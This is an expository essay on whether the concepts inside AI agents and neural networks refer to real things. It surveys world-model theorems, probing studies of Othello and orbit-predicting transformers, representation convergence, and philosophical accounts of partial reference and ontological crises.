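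Unlike the results on passive prediction, this theorem covers variables the agent never senses. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. The doctor can't experiment to see how things have changed. To keep making good decisions after any such change, the doctor must know how treatments affect diseases and how diseases cause symptoms, even though the diseases are hidden.

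The theorem's conditions are severe, because the agent has to cope with interventions on every variable, in every mixture, and no real doctor does. The best decision must also depend on the state of the environment without affecting it. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extended the theorem to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment. The theorem also has rare exceptions in which a variable makes no difference to the best choice, for instance because it changes how much the outcome varies but not the average.

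The analyst supplies the list of variables, which is what matters most for the question of reference. The list must include every common cause in the environment, and each variable must be something one can intervene on. If there are no ghosts, nobody can change a ghost's mood, so the mood won't be on the list. The theorem implies that a robust agent has information about the real hidden causes, but it leaves open whether the agent also has empty concepts.

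### Agents that pursue long goals

An agent can also show what it knows by pursuing different goals in an environment that nobody disturbs. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an environment with a finite number of states, in which an action $a$ taken in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P$. The agent receives goals made up of as many as $n$ steps, such as visiting one state and then another. For every such goal, it succeeds at least $1 - \delta$ times as often as the best possible agent would. From this agent's choices one can compute an estimate $\hat{P}$ that satisfies

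$$|\hat{P} - P| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method again relies on finding where the agent switches. Suppose a door opens 30 percent of the time when a robot pushes it. The robot will push it 100 times, and must say beforehand whether it is aiming for at most $k$ openings or more than $k$. A perfect robot aims for "more than $k$" when $k$ is 29 or less and "at most $k$" when $k$ is 30 or more, so we can infer the 30 percent from its choices.

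With $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is about 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and 0.007 for goals of 10,001 steps. The bound is much less informative about rare events. For $P = 0.001$ and goals of 101 steps, the possible error is almost five times the probability, so the agent may not have learned that the event can happen. A second theorem shows that if an agent pursues only goals due immediately after its first action, its choices put no useful bound on any of these probabilities, even if the agent is optimal.

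Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption about $\delta$. The average error was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This makes the result more relevant to imperfect agents, though the environment was tiny.

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment, so it doesn't cover latents. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about latents to be equally flexible in an environment it only partly sees. Their theorem requires less causal knowledge than the earlier one. If two variables change together, an agent can pursue any goal in an undisturbed environment without knowing which affects the other.

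*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to hidden states and to agents that choose at random. The extension requires $\delta$ below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between two incompatible goals does at least half as well as the best agent, yet its choices reveal nothing. Under that condition, a capable agent's choices determine the probabilities of moving between hidden states, even if all the states look the same to the agent.

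Surprisingly, an agent could know this much about states it can't tell apart, because its goals refer to the true states. Suppose the robot can't see or feel anything. It can still wander at random until it has happened to push the door 100 times, and it needs to know only which outcome is more likely before it starts. It may achieve its goal without realising it. Cifuentes notes that if the goals concerned observations instead, an optimal agent wouldn't need to know the underlying world. A penalty for taking a long time might also make the theorem false.

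The theorem therefore covers latents only by assuming that the agent's goals are already about hidden states. It doesn't explain how a goal could be about something hidden, such as a spouse's happiness, which was Wentworth's problem.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) weakens the demands on the agent in another way. The agent only has to do well on average over a set of test goals, and it may use randomness in its choices. This is enough to recover the effects of actions, but not counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened in a particular case if the agent had acted differently.

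Suppose two drugs each cure half of those who take them. In one town, a hidden trait makes the same people respond to both drugs, while in another, each person responds to exactly one. If every patient gets only one drug and the doctor can't tell in advance who will respond, the doctor will have the same success rate in both towns. Even perfect treatment decisions would therefore not be evidence for the concept of such a trait.

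All these methods also depend on giving the agent an explicit description of each task or intervention and observing what it does. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* considers an agent that gets no such description and has only its own experience. Any information it has about the world must then be in its memory. This setting is closer to the question about concepts, since we would expect to find an agent's latents in its memory.

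### From information to reference

When Richens and colleagues say that an agent contains a world model, they mean that one could compute the model from the agent's choices. They say that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, and that it doesn't support deeper claims about what the agent knows. An agent betting on the painted tape could follow a printed list that gives the right bet for each value of $q$. One could work out from the list which machine was printing, even though no entry would stand for the machine.

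They also describe a version of their theorem for an agent that does well by the standards of its own model, accurate or not, and the same method then recovers that model. If a believer's choices were consistent enough, one could use them to reconstruct her beliefs about how ghosts respond to noise, lamb and visitors. So the method doesn't distinguish a model of the world from a model of things that don't exist. The connection with the world comes from assuming that the agent really succeeds.

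A physician who has never heard that mosquitoes spread malaria might blame fevers on bad air from marshes and predict more fevers near them after warm evenings. If she does better than chance on new cases, this shows that fevers follow a pattern and that she has information about it, but her knowledge of marshes and weather could account for all of her success.

If she predicted fevers as well as anyone could from the town's past records, we could tell the causal state of those records from her state of mind. Her belief that "the air is bad this week" might track that state, in which case it would correspond to a real difference between histories, such as whether an outbreak is under way. But the records would be the same whether air or insects carried the disease.

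Interventions could expose her mistake. Draining the marsh reduces fevers, as she expects, but so does a bed net that lets air through. She might respond by deciding that bad air can't pass through fine mesh. Suppose she keeps revising her theory in this way until she makes good decisions under every intervention, including the release of infected mosquitoes far from any marsh. If her situation meets the other conditions of Richens and Everitt's theorem, an analyst could recover the true causal relations between marshes, mosquitoes, nets and fevers from her decisions, even if she has never thought about mosquitoes.

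Her accurate predictions do not by themselves establish that "bad air" has come to refer to mosquitoes. That conclusion requires two more premises. The first is that the information about mosquitoes belongs to this one concept, rather than being spread over her many rules about nets and marshes. Looking inside her model might show whether it does. The second is a premise about what makes a concept refer. On a teleosemantic account, her concept may refer to mosquitoes because learning has shaped it to track them. On a descriptive account, it refers to nothing as long as she insists that it is a kind of air. Supporters of the two accounts could agree about which predictions she will get right and which patients she will save.

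## Tests on trained neural networks

Researchers can look inside an artificial neural network to see whether its information about a subject belongs to one concept or to many separate rules, which nobody can do with the physician's information about mosquitoes. A network turns its input into an output through several layers of arithmetic, and researchers can record every intermediate number, known as an activation. They can also change some activations and let the network finish its calculation.

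Discussions of these experiments often confuse three claims. Suppose a network learns to predict creaks in an old house from recordings of earlier creaks. If researchers can compute the temperature of the timbers from the network's activations, the temperature is decodable. If changing those activations to match a colder night changes the predicted creaks accordingly, the network uses those activations to make its predictions. The third claim, that the activations refer to temperature, might still be false. They might refer to the time of night, if the house always cools on the same schedule, or only to a pattern in the recordings.

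Decoding alone is weak evidence because a network's activations usually preserve much of its input. A powerful enough decoder could therefore work out almost anything that follows from the input, even if the network itself never does.

### A board the network never saw

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move flips any opposing discs caught in a line between the new disc and another of the same colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on 20 million random games. It received only lists of moves such as "A4", without the rules or a picture of the board.

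The trained network's first choice of next move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves. That copy made illegal predictions only 0.02 percent of the time.

The researchers then trained probes, which are small programs that compute a chosen quantity from a network's activations. These probes classified each square as empty, black or white. The best one had an error rate of 1.7 percent. The same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26 percent on a network with random weights, so the probe's own power doesn't explain the low error rate on the trained network.

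A linear probe for disc color, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, was wrong more than 20 percent of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that a linear probe was right up to 99.6 percent of the time when it instead classified discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). This explains the earlier errors, because a disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn, and no weighted sum of ownership and turn can express that either-or condition.

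"Black" and "mine" are competing accounts of what the network's variable refers to. They match on black's turns and differ on white's, so researchers could use the games to test which is right. This would be harder if the two accounts matched throughout the data.

To test whether the network used its representation of the board, both groups edited its activations. Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "mine" to make one of the opponent's discs count as the player's own, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves left out, from 2.72 to 0.10. Editing a square to make it empty reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02. Li and colleagues had found that such edits worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, so the network can't have been looking up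 positions from its training games.

The network seems to use other methods alongside the board to predict moves, though. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggested that simpler rules might be enough when few squares are empty. But their edits still worked late in the game, with an average of 0.11 errors, which suggests that the network still uses the board then.

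In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models. They reported up to 99 percent accuracy in linking the models' features to the board without labelled examples, and found that the models had learned similar features. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes the research as showing that the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find legal moves. This description is more accurate for the first half of the game than for the second.

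*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and treats the board variables as an internal model of an external state. But a program chose the moves in the random games, so the external state was at most a position in a game that existed only as data. The list of moves also determines the position, so "the current position" and "this summary of the input" match in every game.

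An account based on learning supports the view that these variables refer to the board position, because the position explains why some moves were legal and therefore why training produced the variables. The structure of the game alone doesn't determine which square a variable stands for, since rotating the board 180 degrees turns every legal game into another legal game, with H5 in place of A4. The network's variable for A4 stands for that square partly because the input symbol "A4" affects the variable in a way that "H5" doesn't.

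*A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) objects that the decoded board applies only to Othello and lacks the mechanism that generates the moves. This is a fair objection to calling the board a complete world model, but a weaker one to saying that it refers to something, since a person can refer to trees without knowing how they grow.

### Belief states

A list of Othello moves determines the board, but evidence usually leaves an agent uncertain. Suppose a machine has two hidden settings. It prints a 1 with probability 0.9 in setting A and 0.1 in setting B, and after each symbol it changes setting with probability 0.1. An observer who starts by giving each setting a probability of 0.5 and then sees a 1 should raise the probability of setting A to 0.9. The possible change of setting lowers this to 0.82, and a second 1 raises it to about 0.98. The observer's current probabilities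 for the hidden settings are called a belief state.

If a machine has three settings, each belief state can be drawn as a point in a triangle. For some machines, the points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal, a shape whose parts resemble the whole. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Adam Shai and colleagues trained transformers on the output of such machines. They found that a linear map from the activations to the triangle reproduced the fractal. In one case, the activations also differed between belief states that implied the same probabilities for the next symbol but different probabilities for later symbols.

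An ideal observer updates its beliefs one symbol at a time, whereas a transformer processes many symbols in parallel. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues found that the activations followed a modified form of Bayesian updating that suits this parallel design, and they could predict the resulting shapes of the activations.

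A linear fit shows that the belief states are decodable. This is impressive but not very surprising in a network that predicts well, since an optimal predictor has to track the causal states of what it predicts. The fit can't show that the network's variable refers to the settings of a particular machine. A network trained on the tape of 0s and 1s would develop the same activations whether the machine behind it read the tape or printed words.

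### How a network fills in the gaps

A probe can find only a quantity that researchers thought to look for, and finding it doesn't show that the network would rely on it in a new task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) therefore tested how networks learn new tasks from a few examples. Such examples are always consistent with many answers, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favor some of those answers over others.

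In one test, Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict the next move of a walker who starts at position 1 on a line of five positions. They then gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained each network further on 100 examples labelled by position. They repeated this with 100 sets of examples. The moves "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2. If a network groups sequences by the walker's position, it should give these two sequences the same label every time, even if the label is wrong.

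Let $\phi(x)$ be the state that a sequence $x$ leads to, and $\hat m(x)$ the network's answer after the further training. The two measures are

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m(x) = \hat m(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat m(x) = \hat m(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

R-IB measures whether the network gives the same answer for inputs that share a state, and D-IB measures whether it gives different answers for inputs in different states. A network that always answered 1 would have a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 0 means uninformative and 1 means perfect.

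They ran the test on the walker and on Othello, with five kinds of network. In the table, the number before each arrow is for a network trained only on the labelled examples, and the number after it is for one first trained to predict moves.

| Network | Walker, R-IB | Walker, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
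| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

All five networks had learned their original task. Their first choice was always legal for the walker and legal at least 99.2 percent of the time in Othello. But learning Othello made the transformer no better at treating identical boards alike and worse at telling different boards apart.

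Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks grouped boards by which moves were legal next, and their results support this. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 among different boards with the same legal moves, compared with 0.63 among boards with different legal moves. The other four kinds of network showed the same difference, in both Othello and the walker test. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to output the board itself, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

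A network could contain an accurate variable for every square and still score badly here, so this result need not conflict with the earlier Othello experiments. If the network's activations also carried information about the order of the moves, it might give different labels to two games that reached the same board. It might also give similar boards the same label, which is usually sensible but fails when the labels are random. The Othello scores also concern only the first ten moves. Vafa and colleagues used reorderings of the same ten moves so that a network could not do well just by detecting which moves a game contained.

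In another test by Vafa and colleagues, networks had to learn ordinary facts about the board, such as whether it held more black discs or more white ones. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves was right 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for one that hadn't, so something it had learned about the game clearly carried over. They report that networks with better scores for inductive bias generally did better on such tasks, although the correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.97.

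### Orbits without forces

Their best-known experiment concerns planets. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force between the planet and the sun:

$$F = G\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, described only by the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. On new systems, its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from predicting that the planets would stay put. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

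They then trained copies of the network on 100 small datasets whose outputs depended on the masses, relative positions and velocities, which together make up the Newtonian state. The copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

Next they trained the network to output forces. Given the true forces at 1 percent of the points on the planets' orbits in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula, to summarise its answers. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas. One was

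$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

which doesn't mention distance at all. A simple method that had access to the true state led to Newton's law in all five samples.

A search for a formula will return one even if the network's answers follow no simple rule. The five formulas are therefore evidence that its answers were poor, but not that it had learned five laws of gravity.

An orbit predictor also needs a planet's acceleration rather than the force on it. The acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass, which gives $Gm_{\text{sun}}/r^2$. This doesn't depend on the planet's mass, so a network could predict the orbits of light planets perfectly without any variable for their masses. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this. For our own solar system, they scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1. In the larger test, they gave the network two true values from every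 test orbit, so that only the distance still varied. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better.

Three large language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) mostly did poorly on a small version of the test. Their input was 450 positions from an orbit and the strength of the force at ten of them, but the instructions didn't say that the ten numbers were forces.

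Vafa and colleagues tested how the orbit network extrapolated after further training. They showed that accurate prediction of orbits hadn't given it a concept of force that it could readily apply to a new task. The network could still have contained a variable for force that the new training didn't draw on, since they didn't try to decode force from its activations.

### Looking for the missing force

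In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the network that Vafa and colleagues had released. The network divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval a random starting code, so the codes for neighbouring positions were at first no more alike than those for distant ones. After training, the best linear fit from these codes to position explained only 86 percent of the variance. Liu and colleagues argue that a network without an accurate map of positions can't reliably compute distances, let alone forces. But the network's predictions were extremely accurate, so it may have stored positions in a way that a linear fit misses, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is possible in principle.

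They then trained smaller networks on simpler orbits, using exact coordinates, and varied how many past positions the network could see. The table gives the approximate share of variance that a linear probe could account for:

| Positions the network could see | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network that sees only two positions can't fit a curve to the whole orbit. It has to continue the straight line through them and correct for the sun's pull. If the time step $\Delta t$ is short, this means

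$$\mathbf{r}_{i+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_i - \mathbf{r}_{i-1} + (\Delta t)^2\,\mathbf{a}(\mathbf{r}_i)$$

where $\mathbf{r}_i$ is the position at step $i$ and $\mathbf{a}$ is the acceleration. In these simulations every sun had the same mass, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. The task therefore almost forces the network to compute the force. With 100 positions, the network can fit an ellipse and follow it.

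The network that saw 100 positions made better predictions, but its variable for force was less accurate. Its concepts may still refer to something in the world, even if it lacks Newton's concept of force. The length of an ellipse's long axis is a real property of an orbit, so a variable that tracks it has a good candidate for a referent.

Liu and colleagues describe the earlier result as showing that gravitational forces did not emerge in the network's internal representations, which is a stronger claim than Vafa and colleagues tested. Liu and colleagues' own evidence comes from linear probes, which test whether the force can be decoded from those representations. They didn't alter the force variable to see whether the predicted orbit would bend, as it should if the network uses that variable.

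### The same picture from two networks

Two networks can produce the same output for every input while organising their calculations quite differently. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* with networks that each draw one picture. Such a network takes the position of a point and returns its colour. The picture includes the output for every point, so it is a complete record of the network's behaviour.

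One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which ones should have "offspring" with small random changes. Over many generations, users bred a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues then trained another network with the same layout to reproduce the skull, using stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, and the two pictures look identical.

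Each activation in these networks can also be drawn as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate activations correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the two sides don't match until the final layer. Changing a single weight in the bred network can alter the mouth's height or make the skull wink, whereas changing any one weight in the trained network only distorts the picture.

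Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it splits one regularity into separate pieces, and entangled, because those pieces interfere with each other. If the physician's information about mosquitoes were fractured, an analyst could decode it, but the physician would have no single concept that refers to mosquitoes.

Kumar and colleagues looked at the main directions in which the activations varied and also changed the weights in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, and the bred one still produced meaningful variations. This makes it less plausible that the trained network has a tidy variable for the mouth that is visible only in some combination of activations, though it can't rule out every possible combination.

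The two networks were also produced in very different ways. Picbreeder's users kept choosing pictures whose offspring interested them, which favours networks where small changes have meaningful effects. The other network was trained by gradient descent only to match one finished picture. The comparison therefore shows that identical behaviour doesn't guarantee similar internal structure, but it doesn't show how often large networks are fractured.

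*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such cases as representations that are equivalent under observation but differ under intervention. In the skull networks, the intervention changes the network rather than the world.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that language models have the same fault. Their first example is the 2020 model GPT-3, which correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers three times out of three but failed every time with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. They acknowledge that signs of the fault become subtler or disappear in larger models. Those models may have developed a single concept of addition, or they may still use separate methods that now all give the right answer.

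In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) found that seven language models often misapplied concepts they had defined correctly. The models correctly defined concepts such as "slant rhyme" 94 percent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still misclassified about 27 percent of examples and failed about 40 percent of tasks that required producing or editing examples. We would expect a person to use the same concept when defining a term and when applying it. These models may use different processes for the two, but their behaviour alone can't establish that.

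### When different networks agree

Many networks might develop similar representations, even though two very different networks can produce the same picture. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Their evidence included results from networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text.

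Researchers compare a vision network with a language model by giving many pictures to the first and their captions to the second. They then check whether pictures that produce similar activations in the vision network have captions that produce similar activations in the language model. They compare similarities because each network has its own set of activations, so one can't compare the activations directly. Huh and colleagues found that the agreement between the two kinds of network grew as the language models became more capable.

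Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the size of the networks had inflated some of these scores. Suppose the networks have $d_x$ and $d_y$ activations per layer, all independent with variance 1, and researchers compare them on $n$ pairs. Even if the networks are unrelated, the sum of the squared covariances between their activations has an expected value of

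$$\frac{d_x d_y}{n - 1}$$

which isn't zero. Wider networks can therefore look more alike by chance. Deeper networks have a similar advantage, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. More layers mean more chances of a high score.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times, so that each picture had a random caption, and calculated the score again, including the search for the best layers. From the shuffled scores they obtained a threshold $\tau$, which unrelated networks would exceed at most 5 percent of the time. If the highest possible score is 1, the corrected score is

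$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.44 if the threshold is 0.1, but only 0.17 if it is 0.4.

They applied this to 204 pairings of a vision network with a language model, using 1,024 pictures and captions. The trend weakened considerably for measures of the overall arrangement. The correlation between the score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for the best-known measure and from 0.89 to 0.39 for another.

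A measure based only on nearest neighbours kept its trend, with a correlation of about 0.85 before and after the correction. It finds each item's ten nearest neighbours in each of two networks and counts how many appear in both sets. Unrelated networks of any width have an expected overlap of 10/1,023, or about 1 percent. The networks became more similar in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were. Gröger and colleagues found the same pattern with videos, though only for the larger video networks.

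They say their result refines the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it, because networks that agreed on the whole arrangement would also agree on neighbours. They also caution that there is no true scale of similarity to compare their scores with, so a lack of evidence for global convergence does not prove that there is none.

The agreement about neighbours is still remarkable, because a picture and a sentence have almost nothing in common as data. Either one can be used to find which other items belong nearby, much as with a natural latent. Some shared structure must explain this, but Landau and Keren point out that the agreement doesn't solve the disjunction problem, and they recommend studying what the representations do inside each network.

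A vision network and a language model could also both represent ghosts as closely related to pumpkins and haunted houses, but this similarity would not be evidence that ghosts exist.

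## Concepts that partly refer, and what to do with one that does not

Many concepts that scientists later revised fall between the concept of a tree, which clearly refers to something, and that of a ghost, which probably doesn't. If an agent discovers that a concept its goals depend on is only partly right, or empty, it has to decide what to do about those goals.

### One word for two quantities

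Newton's physics has a single quantity called mass. Special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, has two that could claim the name. A body's rest mass, $m_0$, is the same however fast the body moves. Its relativistic mass, $m$, grows with its speed $v$:

$$m = \frac{m_0}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. A body with a rest mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms at 60 percent of the speed of light.

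Newton held that momentum is mass times velocity and that a body's mass doesn't depend on its speed. The first claim is true only of relativistic mass and the second only of rest mass. Hartry Field argued in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) that Newton's use of the word doesn't determine which quantity he meant, so "mass" partially referred to each.

On Field's account, a sentence containing a word that partly refers is true if both readings of the word make it true, false if both make it false, and otherwise neither. "Of two bodies moving at the same speed, the one with more mass is harder to speed up" is true. Newton's claims about momentum and speed are each neither true nor false, but together they are false, because each reading makes one of them false. A theory can therefore be wrong as a whole even though its main term partly refers and many of its sentences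 are true.

Newton had no reason to notice that the two quantities differ, because at the Earth's orbital speed, about 30 kilometres per second, the difference is five parts in a billion.

Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend thought the break between the theories was so deep that one can't strictly derive Newton's mechanics from Einstein's. Rivadulla, in *The Newtonian limit of relativity theory and the rationality of theory change* (2004), disagrees, arguing that special relativity supports treating mass as a characteristic property of an object. That suggests "mass" referred to rest mass all along, and Newton was slightly wrong about momentum. Most physicists now use the word this way, but textbooks once commonly used it for relativistic mass too. Field's answer still seems better, because a later choice between the two can't have changed what Newton was referring to.

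### Dephlogisticated air

Many eighteenth-century chemists thought that things give off a substance called phlogiston when they burn, and that a flame in a closed jar goes out once the air can hold no more of it. In 1774 Joseph Priestley heated mercuric oxide and collected a gas in which a candle burned unusually well. He concluded that the gas contained very little phlogiston and could absorb a lot, so he called it dephlogisticated air. Lavoisier later called it oxygen.

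Phlogiston does not exist, so nobody has ever removed it from air. But when Priestley reported that a mouse lived longer in dephlogisticated air than in ordinary air, he seems to have said something true about oxygen.

Philip Kitcher proposed in 1978 that we ask what each use of the term referred to, rather than what the term as a whole referred to. In his account, each use goes back to an event in which someone fixed a referent, either by describing it or by having it in front of them. When Priestley wrote about the mouse, his use of the term went back to the gas in his jar and referred to oxygen, but when he explained what remains after air loses its phlogiston, his use went back to a description that nothing satisfies. Kitcher (1982) gives the view in more detail and applies it to the concept of a gene.

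The account needs a way to sort the uses, which is hard to supply. In "dephlogisticated air contains no phlogiston and is good to breathe", a single use of the term seems to get its reference from both the description and the gas in the jar. We can choose whichever reading makes Priestley right only because we already know about oxygen.

The account may also be too generous to failed theories. In 1871 the chemist William Odling suggested that phlogiston had been an early name for what his contemporaries called potential energy. In 1982 the philosophers C. L. Hardin and Alexander Rosenberg suggested that "ether" had referred to the electromagnetic field. Laudan replied that by such a loose standard Aristotle's talk of natural places would refer to gravity. By the same standard, the believer in the old house would refer to something when she complains that "that ghost" woke her again, because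 her words trace back to a real event involving cooling timbers.

The two cases differ in how much the speaker gets right about the supposed referent. Priestley knew where his gas came from, how things burned in it and how long a mouse could breathe it, and all of this was true of oxygen. The believer is right that the timbers make noises at night, but wrong to think they have memories, moods and intentions. This is a difference of degree, so in some cases it will be unclear whether the concept refers.

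David Papineau (1996) accepts that consequence for terms that get their meaning from a theory. Some of the theory's assumptions clearly belong to the definition of a term, some clearly don't, and nobody has decided about the rest. If something satisfies the assumptions that clearly belong but not the undecided ones, it is indeterminate whether the term refers. Papineau's example is "belief". The philosopher Stephen Stich and two colleagues argued in 1990 that if the brain has no internal states with the right causal structure, there are no beliefs. Stich later decided there was no fact of the matter. Papineau agrees with this later verdict, but his reason is that nobody has decided whether the assumption about causal structure is part of what "belief" means.

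Phlogiston might be a borderline case. According to Hasok Chang's *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* (2010), Kitcher grants that the phlogiston theory and Lavoisier's fitted the evidence about equally well at first. Kitcher's case against phlogiston rests on evidence from the 1780s about weights, which indicated that burning takes in oxygen and gives off nothing like phlogiston. But the phlogiston theory had correctly grouped burning, rusting and breathing as one kind of process, the reverse of smelting a metal from its ore.

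Ladyman (2011), in *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism*, argues that phlogiston theory got some of the world's causal structure right and that some of its central terms can count as referring, but concludes that a defence of realism shouldn't depend on whether they do. An agent whose goals are about phlogiston can't ignore that question so easily.

### When a goal depends on the concept

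Abram Demski's variations on *The Pointers Problem* use depression as an example. People talk about it as a single hidden condition that causes various symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce each other. Modeling five such problems takes ten links if every pair is connected, but five if each problem is connected to a single latent variable. A mind with limited capacity therefore has a reason to use the latent variable even if no single condition exists.

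Someone who uses the latent also assumes an extra fact, which could logically differ even if all five problems stayed the same. If she wants an AI system to cure depression, and its model contains only the ten links, nothing in the model corresponds to what she asked for. Demski doesn't want the system to merely convince her that depression was cured.

De Blanc calls this kind of problem an "ontological crisis" when it affects an agent's own goals, using "ontology" to mean a world model. Defining the agent's goals over its observables would avoid the problem, but he finds this unsatisfactory because the agent's builders, like most people, have wishes about the world itself.

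### Matching states by how they behave

de Blanc treats the old and new models as machines with a finite number of hidden states. Both accept the same actions and produce the same kinds of observation. His method looks for a map $\phi$ that gives each new state $t$ a probability of matching each old state $s$. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to:

$$U_{\text{new}}(t) = \sum_s \phi(s \mid t)\, U_{\text{old}}(s)$$

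A second map, $\psi$, goes from old states to new ones. To test the maps, one translates a new state into the old model, works out what an action would do there, and translates the result back. This should agree with what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict similar observations, and the whole test should work in the other direction. If $T^a$ contains the probabilities of moving between states after action $a$, and $O$ contains the probabilities of the observations, de Blanc's total mismatch is in effect

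$$\sum_a \Big[ D(T^a_{\text{new}} \,\|\, \psi T^a_{\text{old}} \phi) + D(T^a_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \phi T^a_{\text{new}} \psi) \Big] + D(O_{\text{new}} \,\|\, O_{\text{old}} \phi) + D(O_{\text{old}} \,\|\, O_{\text{new}} \psi)$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. A program starts with random maps and adjusts them to make the total as small as it can.

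De Blanc tried this on the agent that thinks its corridor has four places when it has five. The agent's goal is to stand at the right end. The best of ten searches gave these matches:

| Place in the new model | Matching place in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability about 0.5 each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The right end of the new corridor gets a utility of 1 and every other place gets 0, so the agent still goes where it should. But even the best maps fit rather badly in the middle. A step right from the third place always leads to the fourth, whereas on de Blanc's figures, translating into the old model and back gives the fourth place a probability of only 0.36 and the right end about 0.5.

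Colthurst (2013) objects that a utility function carried over in this way can become a step function whose jumps depend only on how the old model divided things up. A reader replied that the map is probabilistic and can change smoothly. The corridor example supports this reply, because if the agent had wanted to stand in the second place, the middle of the new corridor would be worth about 0.5, instead of all or nothing.

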